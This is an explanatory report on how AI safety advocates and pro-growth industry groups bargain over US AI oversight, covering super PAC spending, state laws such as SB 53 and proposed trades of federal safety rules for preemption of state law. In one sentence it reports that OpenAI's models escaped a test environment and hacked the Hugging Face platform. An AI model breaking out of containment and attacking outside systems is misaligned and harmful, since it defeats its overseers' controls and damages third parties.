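# How safety-first and capability-first camps negotiate the oversight of AI

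## The two camps, what they bargain over and the terms used

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the laws, inspections and agreements that let people outside a company check what it builds. The hardest arguments about oversight concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Lawmakers often define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act and the FRONTIER Act in Congress both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

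Two loose camps have formed over AI rules. The safety-first camp wants binding limits or checks on the most advanced AI, even if they slow development somewhat. The capability-first camp wants companies to develop and deploy AI fast, under few rules, preferably a single national set. The policy writer Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, calls them "safetyists" and "accelerationists" and sees their old divisions in the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. He also thinks they have more in common than they admit, since both take the technology seriously and want to see its potential realised. The camps have opposed each other over most proposed rules, but several rules now in force came out of negotiation between them.

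### Who stands where

In the United States, campaign money shows most clearly who belongs to which camp. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* lists its backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the search company Perplexity. In a launch statement carried in Albany CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the PAC's leaders said "economic growth, national security, and global leadership" were at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that they also complained of a "vast force" trying to slow deployment and "erect a patchwork of regulation", meaning different rules in different states.

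Public First, the rival network, formed months later to counter Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, donated $1 million to Public First. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit affiliated with the network, and said in its July announcement that the money cannot be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts midterm spending at more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future.

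Anthropic's position shows that the dispute is not simply between companies and critics. It trains frontier models, yet in its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that a government agency should be able to fine developers, including itself, and in some cases stop them deploying a model. It also argues for American leadership in AI and for tighter export controls on chips to protect that lead. Gizmodo reports that critics see these proposals as a way to make the market harder for newcomers. Anthropic (2026) had already replied in February that transparency rules, for example, should apply only to the companies that build the most powerful models. Its framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds exempt start-ups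 but do less for a well-funded challenger about to cross them, so the charge of self-interest still holds in a weaker form, though it does not settle whether the rules are good.

OpenAI has taken both sides. It supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and lobbied in 2025 against SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. In August 2026, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter, a month after it learned that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). By September, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, was calling for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Brockman, meanwhile, had given Leading the Future $25 million. He backed out of giving another $25 million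 after employees protested, NDTV Profit reports.

The split between the camps does not follow party lines either. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, and considered it "unfixable", although the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is also a Republican. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then unseated a Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Public First Action backed the Republican Marsha Blackburn for governor of Tennessee; she had opposed an attempt in Congress to bar state AI laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026). Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needs regulation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.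 It also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then supported state rules that its funders oppose. These cases show that both lobbies want allies in both parties. But the parties still differ: dozens of the Democrats who won in November had run on anti-tech platforms.

Each camp is also divided over how far to go. On the safety-first side, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, while Anthropic's framework would let development continue under testing and penalties. On the capability-first side, the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Matt Schruers of the Computer and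 Communications Industry Association, however, told a panel in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". He wants consistent rules across the 50 states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Stated positions can be a poor guide here. In a CNBC interview that Rep. Lieu's office reposted, Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, denied that the group was against state laws and pointed to its support for New York's. Yet the group had put $8 million towards defeating that law's architect, Alex Bores, in a congressional primary. The two positions are not easy to reconcile, though a lobby may object less to an existing law than to the next one its author writes.

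### The votes neither camp has

Neither camp can pass much legislation alone, so both seek support from groups whose main concerns are different. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) quotes a passage from a letter in which advocacy organisations urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support. The passage lists rising costs, harm to children, lost jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, but not engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI systems, which are the safety-first camp's usual concerns.

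Child-safety groups probably have the most influence. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session on an AI bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Drafters take this influence into account. Fiefia's bill paired its public safety plans with child protection plans for large chatbots, and the FRONTIER Act would leave state protections for minors in place.

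Unions are a less settled ally. Leicht argues that they united easily with child-safety groups against a ten-year moratorium, because it would block the bills each group wanted, but that uniting them behind any particular safety rule will be much harder. He wrote before the midterms, when he saw no public interest in frontier risks. That observation is now dated, since several candidates raised broad dangers from AI in their victory speeches and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of human extinction. Leicht's point about unions does not depend on that observation, because a union that wants help for displaced workers can still get a bill that deals only with that.

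Researchers who study present harms, such as surveillance or the working conditions of data labourers, have a longer-running dispute with the safety-first camp. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, described "ethicists" who dismissed talk of catastrophe as hype and "doomers" who treated existing harms as trivial. The paper proposed a shared agenda: expertise inside government, better measurement of AI systems, outside audits, public tracking of incidents, disclosure, and clear liability. Each measure serves both groups for different reasons. For example, an incident database records present harms and may also give early warning of worse ones.

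### What the camps bargain over

The two camps have agreed most easily on disclosure. SB 53 requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Utah's bill and Anthropic's framework use the same 15-day deadline. The camps have moved on to disputing what counts as an incident. OpenAI now wants developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to notify any organisation whose systems a model breaks into at that stage.

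Outside audits go further than published plans, because a company can publish a plan and still be the only judge of its own work. Anthropic proposes that each large developer engage an evaluator with no financial interest in it, and give the evaluator its unredacted risk report and access to its strongest models. The evaluator would publish a review explaining where it disagrees with the developer. Developers might shop for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic also suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. In the Senate, John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been drafting a bill, and Stan reports that the dispute there is over who runs the tests. Klobuchar insists on a role for government experts.

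Liability determines who pays when a system does damage. Arnold and Toner argue for it because if nobody is clearly accountable, nobody has a strong reason to make the product safe. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, one from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers and operators. A developer might accept federal rules in return for protection from such suits, an exchange that Anthropic's framework rules out.

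The largest concession the safety-first camp seeks is government power to block a model's release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Senate draft would let the government stop certain releases and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic lists further limits on this power, including a rule that the agency may act only on specified violations, not on its own estimate of the risk.

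The capability-first camp wants preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. Proposals differ widely in how much state law they would displace. The old moratorium would have stopped state AI regulation for ten years, and a House discussion draft would freeze it for three. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and leave most other state law alone. A federal floor is weaker still because it sets a national minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, though someone then has to decide which laws are stricter. The preemption trade, the deal at the centre of the argument, would establish federal safety rules for frontier models in return for preempting some state AI laws.

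This bargaining takes place in three settings, all of which Lehane's statement of OpenAI's plans mentions. In Congress and state legislatures, a large enough majority can bind those who voted against it. Rival laboratories can agree on common standards "with or without government support", as Lehane puts it, but these bind only the laboratories that join. Governments can negotiate compatible rules with one another, but again no higher authority can enforce the result.

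### A bargain in numbers

To show how the trade is supposed to work, consider an example in which Congress is deciding whether to impose safety rules on frontier developers and whether to displace stricter state laws. The figures are invented and represent how much each camp likes an outcome, with the safety-first camp's value first.

| | Stricter state laws survive | Federal law displaces them |
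|---|---|---|
| **No federal safety rules** | No federal law: 4 and 3 | Preemption alone: 1 and 8 |
| **Federal safety rules** | Federal floor: 8 and 1 | Safety rules with preemption: 6 and 5 |

A party's fallback is what it can expect if no deal is made, and it refuses any deal worth less. Here the fallback is the value of having no federal law, which is 4 for the safety-first camp and 3 for the capability-first camp. The safety-first camp's value is well above zero because states have already acted. Leicht argues similarly that offering to write SB 53 into federal law would not win that camp over, because it already has SB 53 and sees little danger of losing it.

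If the camps negotiate the two questions separately, they agree on neither. Preemption alone would raise the capability-first camp from 3 to 8 but drop the safety-first camp from 4 to 1, so the safety-first camp refuses. A federal floor alone would raise the safety-first camp to 8 but leave the capability-first camp with 1, below its fallback of 3, so the capability-first camp refuses. Only safety rules with preemption beat both fallbacks, giving the safety-first camp 6 and the capability-first camp 5. Economists and diplomats use the term issue linkage for settling two questions together so that each party gains on the one it cares about more. This deal is easier to reach because preemption hurts the safety-first camp less when federal rules replace the state ones (a fall from 8 to 6) than when nothing does (from 4 to 1).

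Neither camp gets its favourite outcome, so each has a reason to hold out, and a camp that expects its fallback to improve has a reason to wait. The camps also don't know each other's true figures, which creates one opportunity for a broker, a person or body that helps opposed camps reach agreement.

The example also assumes that each camp is a veto player, meaning that no decision can be made without its consent. Without that assumption, neither camp would need to trade. If the capability-first camp could legislate alone, it would choose preemption alone and get 8, while the safety-first camp would choose the floor. The assumption is roughly right in Congress, where most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and the president can veto what passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January,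 four short of the 60 needed.

A deal that beats both fallbacks can still fail if one side doubts that the other will keep it. Suppose preemption starts on the day the president signs, while the safety rules wait for an agency to write them, and a later administration starves the agency of money. The safety-first camp would then be left with preemption alone, worth 1. If it puts the chance that the rules survive at *p*, the deal is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to it, which exceeds its fallback of 4 only when *p* is above 0.6. The capability-first camp has its own version of the worry, since a later Congress might restore the states' powers and keep the federal rules, leaving it with 1. By the same sum it needs a chance above 0.5 that preemption lasts. (The earlier comparisons needed only the order of the figures; these two thresholds depend on their size.)

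Both sides need a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because they would detect a breach and penalize it. Congress could provide part of one by delaying preemption until the safety rules are in force. That would reassure the safety-first camp, but the capability-first camp would have to wait for the preemption it is making concessions to get.

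## The case for trading safety rules for a single national standard

The preemption trade took its current form in October 2025. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the Trump administration, drafted a federal bill and defended it, mostly on legal grounds, in *Be It Enacted* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. A week later Leicht argued, mostly from political timing, that both camps should accept a deal of this kind while they still could.

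### Ball's bill

Ball worries that states will pass AI laws of mixed quality, and so many of them that they hold the technology back. He also thinks it is too early for detailed rules, because Americans have not agreed on what AI is or what they want from it. To allow more time, his bill would bar states for three years from enacting laws aimed at AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. States could still regulate how people use AI, for instance by limiting what therapists or schools do with it. General laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would still apply to AI.

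In return, developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish a document explaining how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers whose language models have many monthly users would have to publish a model specification, which sets out how the developer intends the model to behave, with an annex on any changes it makes for children. Because the thresholds are separate, some companies would have to publish only one of the two. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably have to publish only the specification. Safe Superintelligence, which spends large sums on research and plans no public product until it reaches superintelligence, would have to publish only the safety document.

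Neither duty specifies what a developer must build, because Ball expects prescriptive rules to cause more problems than they solve. When an AI system harms someone, he would rely on the common law, the judge-made law under which injured people can already sue.

The bar on state laws would lapse after three years, but the disclosure duties would be permanent. In the House draft of June 2026, by contrast, both would lapse after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Permanent disclosure duties favour the safety-first camp on paper, but the gain is small because California had just enacted SB 53, on which Ball modelled the disclosures, and most frontier developers already wrote such documents. Ball himself describes disclosure as about as modest a concession for three years of preemption as anyone could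 hope for, which is a good argument to put to industry but a poor one to put to the safety-first camp.

### Why Leicht would settle early

Leicht starts from public attention. As people encounter AI in their own lives, they begin to care about it, and politicians notice. The public's concerns about AI grow out of existing worries, which in late 2025 were about jobs and children's safety. He saw no comparable concern about catastrophic risk.

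Leicht thinks safety advocates, who often take comfort from rising attention to AI, are confusing two contests. Voters who dislike AI tend to favor regulating it, which helps the safety-first side in its old contest with the capability-first camp. But a much larger contest is forming, in which unions, child-safety groups and populists in both parties set the agenda and neither camp has much influence. A senator worried about jobs has no reason to take up a bill on frontier models when a bill about jobs is available. Safety advocates could try to add a frontier-model clause to the jobs bill, but Leicht doubts it would survive. Drafters who need one more vote cut whatever lacks a strong constituency. Leading the Future, the capability-first super PAC, might be unable to stop a popular child-safety bill but still able to get a frontier clause removed from it.

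*The Devil You Know*, Leicht's follow-up essay, describes a different kind of decline for the capability-first camp. The camp's influence in Washington comes mainly through the "tech right", the Silicon Valley wing of President Trump's coalition. This group brings expertise, money and business connections, but few voters, so it has got its way mostly on subjects that few voters follow, such as cryptocurrency. Once AI affects wages and electricity bills, the tech right has to fight Republicans who do bring voters, and by 2028 presidential candidates may see it as a liability. Leicht warns safety advocates against welcoming this decline, because he expects populists who understand the technology less well to take over and thinks they would be harder to bargain with.

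If all this is right, both camps have more influence over AI policy now than they will have later, and each should use it to get legislation passed. A settlement would also free money. Leicht (2025), in *The Night Before Preemption*, put the funds committed to the two rival super PACs at $150 million and expected the PACs to waste much of it fighting over the same few candidates.

### A higher price than Ball's

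Leicht broadly endorses Ball's plan but thinks it offers the safety-first camp too little beyond SB 53. Agreeing to any preemption would also risk that camp's alliances with unions and child-safety groups. He would add at least something like fairly hands-off testing of models before release, or light entity-based regulation, which places duties on a whole company instead of on each model. The safety-first camp would have to accept preemption beyond frontier safety, in other areas where state laws could conflict. It would also have to keep provisions about present harms out of the bill, because every addition makes the deal less attractive to the capability-first side.

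Leicht has since changed his terms. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht (2026) told the capability-first camp that a bill passed after the midterms would need at least an active labour policy and some form of third-party oversight. The oversight goes beyond what he asked for in October, when he also told safety advocates to leave out additions like the labour policy. The change is probably a sensible adjustment to a Congress in which more members want something done about AI, but it gives up part of the original idea that the two camps could settle the matter largely between themselves.

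### Talks in private

Leicht wants the first talks to happen in private. If safety groups negotiate openly with their opponents and the deal collapses, their allies will punish them. Whichever camp asks first in public will also look desperate, which weakens its bargaining position. He suggests that the organisations with the fewest commitments to allies signal first that they are open to talks. Researchers close to the safety-first camp could then publish a counterproposal to Ball's, and more senior people would join as the terms became clearer. Groups that could never endorse the deal might voice mild objections in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight it. He thinks the capability-first camp came to accept SB 53 in much the same way.

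In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) addresses the obvious democratic objection to his advice, which is that it delays some of the public's say. He admits that it does and that this troubles him. But he argues that frontier rules need precision, that a second-best version can do more harm than good, and that precision rarely survives a loud public fight. He thinks elected representatives are entitled to work out a solution first and let voters judge them on their record. This defends legislators who negotiate quietly better than it defends lobby groups that object in public to a deal they have privately agreed to let through, because voters cannot easily judge a record when some of the participants have disguised their part in it.

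Leicht accepts that Congress might pass nothing even if the camps agree. He thinks the attempt would still be useful, because many on the capability-first side believe that safety groups oppose all preemption, favour any regulation and follow one party's line. A serious offer would be evidence against that. It would also make later talks easier, and might persuade the super PAC Leading the Future to spend its money on other fights. Because the attempt would be secret, its failure could only change the minds of people who knew about it. That may be enough, since a super PAC has few donors and strategists.

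Leicht reports in *A Coalition For The Future* that a "grand bargain" on preemption dominated many backroom conversations in autumn 2025 at The Curve, a three-day conference in Berkeley for AI researchers, policy writers and people from both camps. Most people he spoke to there would have enacted the bargain if they could. He also describes deep distrust, with attendees wondering whether the other side meant what it said and whether they could get more by tricking it. In the following weeks, he saw relations both worsen and improve. A public call to prohibit superintelligence confirmed many observers' fears about the safety movement, but Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, published a measured account of his disagreements with the movement, and many safety advocates replied in the same tone.

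This is one participant's account, and he was arguing for the deal at the time. Nobody surveyed opinions at The Curve. People who choose to attend a conference with their opponents are also more likely than most to favour compromise. Saying that one would enact a deal carries no risk, whereas an organisation that supported it in Washington could lose allies.

### The forecasts behind the argument

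Most of the steps in Leicht's argument are predictions, but public distrust of AI is already measurable. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, with Republicans and Democrats almost equally worried. That distrust may not lead to political action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a multi-country experimental study, tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives moved people's policy views in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action, and support for the most extreme petitions fell. If voters behave the same way outside an experiment, populists will gain less from the issue of AI and jobs than Leicht expects, and the camps will have more time. The result is weak evidence about child safety, where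 parents' groups have already mobilised.

By April 2026 Leicht was discussing an exception to his claim that attention will pass over catastrophic risk. Two left-wing members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had taken up the case for AI safety. He attributed this mostly to their existing hostility to big corporations, and thought their bill too imprecise to make AI safer. The claim about lost influence has more support. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes traditional safety concerns as "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, but it draws on Leicht to explain why, so it does not independently confirm the claim. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the opposite advice, suggesting that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

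The capability-first side has the stronger case for haste, because every new state law is one more that Congress would have to displace. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours preemption, says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets". The safety-first case for haste is less clear. In October 2025, Leicht wanted a deal before the midterms because he expected the politics to be worse afterwards. Three months later, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026), he expected deadlock until the midterms and then a brief opening before the presidential primaries. He now thought congressional Democrats could probably get any law on offer from the next Congress too, on better terms and with more of the credit.

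He can hold both views, because a party may gain from waiting while its safety-advocate allies lose influence within the coalition. He had already argued that delay works well for blocking preemption but poorly for winning safety rules. But the deal needs Democratic votes, and by his own account the Democrats' fallback was improving.

### Whether two camps are enough

A bargain between the camps becomes law only if they can secure the votes, and Leicht's own argument starts from the strength of the groups the bargain would leave out. Those groups had shown their strength before Ball published anything. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a broad moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1, after governors, legislators, consumer advocates and child-safety groups opposed it, as Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* recounts. Leicht replies that the moratorium offered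 nothing in return, so everyone with a grievance could unite against it, whereas a trade would give some of them a reason to leave the opposition. That is true of the safety-first camp, but not of a union or a parents' group, which would lose state protections in exchange for a frontier testing rule it had not asked for.

He suggests adding concessions for one or two lawmakers whose votes are needed, and leaving child safety to separate bills. In June 2026, negotiators instead sought votes by offering concessions to child-safety groups. According to Biometric Update, Senator Marsha Blackburn led talks on a deal that would have exchanged preemption for bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. The same month, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, and that populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley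 were reluctant to give AI companies anything resembling a win.

By July, Leicht had conceded much of this in *The Flood*. He wrote that most of the coalition that beat the moratorium would never trade preemption for narrow safety rules, and that the House draft would in all likelihood never pass. But he was bothered by how safety groups had helped to defeat it.

### How safety groups spend and organise

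Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the House draft. Leicht says the ads linked preemption to murders and school shootings and left out the draft's safety provisions. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the campaign is betting that waiting will bring a better deal and that the broad alliance is worth keeping, and he calls neither bet unreasonable. But a politician who cares about frontier risk and disagrees with the alliance on an issue such as copyright or jobs will have learned that proposing a compromise brings attack ads from the safety side.

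Leicht's remedy is to have many political funds with different allies, so that a national-security Republican and a left-wing populist could each find a safety group they could work with. Employees of AI companies are about to become very rich as their employers go public, and many will want to spend money on safety. Only a handful of organisations can currently use that money, and most of them follow similar tactics. Concentrated spending also prompts opponents to match it. Alex Bores, a safety champion, lost a congressional primary in New York despite some $19 million spent in his support.

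Leicht does not want a mass movement, though. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argued in September 2025 that the policies worth demanding shift too fast for a popular campaign to follow. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would by then have been demanding something unworkable. He also feared that angrier causes would capture the movement, and that opponents would dismiss real public concern as manufactured. He prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which organises young people.

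Leicht makes a similar complaint about the capability-first camp. He argues that Leading the Future raised Bores's profile by attacking him and gave moderate politicians no position on AI risk that they could defend to voters. He wants new funders to back moderates with policies of their own.

A wider variety of safety funds would make it easier to find politicians willing to sponsor a deal, but it would make the deal harder to keep. The capability-first camp would be agreeing partly to end the fight, including the attack ads. If safety money flows through a dozen independent funds, no negotiator for one fund can promise that the others will stop fighting.

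## The case for refusing that trade

Safety groups received an offer close to the preemption trade in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that paired federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Several prominent safety groups rejected it at once. Their reasons are mostly strategic, since they expect more from the states than from Congress. Unions and consumer groups also object that a bargain between AI insiders would lack legitimacy, because it would settle matters for workers, children and other people who had no part in it.

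Both objections get much of their force from the earlier fight over a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025.

### How the moratorium fell

Supporters had attached the moratorium to President Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Under the Senate version, a state that took funds from a $500 million federal broadband programme could not have passed AI laws, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*.

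Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. They feared losing different things. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bans unauthorised AI imitations of musicians' voices. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that other Republicans worried about their states' broadband grants. The Daily Signal, which writes for a conservative audience, warned that states might lose their laws on age verification and on "nudifying" apps, which produce fake nude images. Encode, the youth-led safety group, publicised a letter in which 260 state lawmakers mentioned elderly victims of scams and patients in the health system. In *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, Americans for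 Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigned with Common Sense Media, a children's organisation, and cited transparency rules and protections for artists.

Blackburn first agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies objected in a joint letter that the new wording still endangered children's safety laws, even though it listed them among the exemptions. Blackburn dropped the deal within 24 hours. She told the Senate that it "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that early the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium through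 an amendment sponsored by Blackburn, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins.

Fewer senators had opposed the moratorium than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and the one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. IAPP counts only four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had spoken against the provision from the start. But Republicans held only 53 seats, so four defectors could strip the provision if all 47 senators on the Democratic side joined them.

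Opponents of a bill only have to agree that they prefer current law. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary from the safety-first side, complains that Blackburn worries about the wrong threats, such as child safety, but endorses her view that Congress should not stop the states from acting if it does not act itself. The title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* illustrates the same point. To write a bill, those ten organisations would need a single text that each preferred to what it would get without a deal, and a clause that won over one might remove something another valued. The alliance's success in stopping preemption is therefore weaker evidence that it could pass a bill than that it could block one.

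### What the safety groups say they would lose

ARI opposed the June 2026 draft on the day it appeared. In the group's statement, MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, its president, Brad Carson, said that the bill would turn a floor of state protections into "a federal ceiling". He called this a "generational mistake", because for two decades state lawmakers had acted on technology while Congress stalled. Encode had already opposed the bill in May. In *Voters Warn Trahan*, Billen said for Encode that a freeze would undo protections Massachusetts legislators had fought hard to win.

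Their allies gave more specific reasons for distrusting a federal promise. Rob Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, also quoted in *Voters Warn Trahan*, predicted that modest federal rules would "quickly grow stale and likely not be updated". The Tech Oversight Project (2026) argued that Congress has never passed a comprehensive technology law and then revised it, so it would have to get this one right the first time. This worry is separate from the fear that a later administration will underfund the rules. Even a well-funded rule written for the models of 2026 could be too weak for those of 2029, and under preemption the states could not add to it.

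Not every safety group dismissed the draft's contents. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He still opposed the draft, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest argument for refusal. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone has proposed, but concludes that enacting it as written would do more harm than good. His main concern is that it would block future state laws. States have found it far easier than Congress to legislate on AI, and he expects them to pass stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny.

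In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the safety-first camp accepted a deal worth 6 because its fallback was worth 4. If the camp expects three more years of state lawmaking to raise its fallback to 7, it should refuse the same deal. The freeze in the June draft would expire after three years, which limits the loss from accepting, though Congress could renew the freeze.

Bullock also doubts that anyone can say how many state laws the draft would displace. The draft covers state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain meat was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, whose operations California had no power to regulate. On that reasoning, a state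 law on child safety in chatbots might fall if a company could comply only by retraining its model. A group of 203 state legislators shared this concern. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, opponents predict that the industry would use the clause in court against laws the drafters never meant to affect.

But Bullock would accept a narrower trade. If the draft displaced only the states' laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with federal equivalents, he thinks an overwhelming majority of the safety community would support it or stay neutral. He therefore differs from Leicht, who liked the draft, mainly over the terms of the trade. He also criticises people who reject the approach outright, arguing that without a statute the executive branch will improvise. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export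 controls in a way that forced Anthropic, without due process, to withdraw a model from the public.

Leicht attributes two bets to safety groups, one on getting better terms later and the other on keeping the broad alliance. ARI and Encode mention neither in their statements on the draft, though a group that hoped to get a better deal later would have little reason to announce it. Their commitment to allies, at least, is visible in their choice of partners. They ran their Massachusetts petition with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, the youth group Design It For Us and a local chapter of Indivisible, a progressive network. If ARI had accepted the freeze in return for audits of frontier models, it would have given up laws that these partners were campaigning to keep, and they might well have declined to help it the next time.

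### The campaign against Lori Trahan

On Monday 1 June, three days before the draft was published, ARI announced two advertisements against Trahan in her Massachusetts district. Keller, in *Keller on states' rights and a bizarre AI battle*, puts the cost at six figures and describes both. One plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, suicide and a school shooting. The other cuts from footage of 1960s civil rights marches to the claim that "AI oligarchs" want to roll those rights back, and that Trahan "is taking their side".

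In the announcement, MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, Carson gave the group's reasons. Trahan had said publicly that she was working on a bill to preempt many state laws, and Carson argued that the Trump administration would love to have a Democrat carry its plan. He said she had "many paths" to federal safeguards that wouldn't override state protections for children, privacy and civil rights. In a Boston Globe article that Keller quotes, he took a milder tone, granting that the draft spared general laws and many rules on AI already in use, and that Trahan was right to seek federal standards. But he thought the freeze would still leave the public exposed.

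Trahan told Keller that the draft made the toughest state laws national. She added that it invited the states to help enforce them, because everyone was "a little fearful" of weak enforcement under Trump.

Leicht objects that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions, and wonders how many co-sponsors they scared off. ARI had no public text to weigh on 1 June, which partly excuses the omission. But once the draft was out, ARI still did not mention in its statement the audits and incident reports that the bill would require.

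Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election, so the campaign could hardly have cost her the seat. Keller thought it could achieve little beyond alienating an ally or warning others against working with Republicans. Such a warning may be useful to a group that wants to keep preemption off the agenda while its own prospects improve. If better terms do arrive, however, ARI will need a member of Congress to sponsor a compromise, and the campaign against Trahan may discourage members from doing so.

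### Who would pay for the deal

Unions and consumer groups object to more than the terms of the trade. In September 2026, Perriello described in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* a deep divide on the campaign trail between how the public and the powerful think about AI. NAFTA was the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, and many American unions remember it as a deal that leaders of both parties supported and that hurt factory workers.

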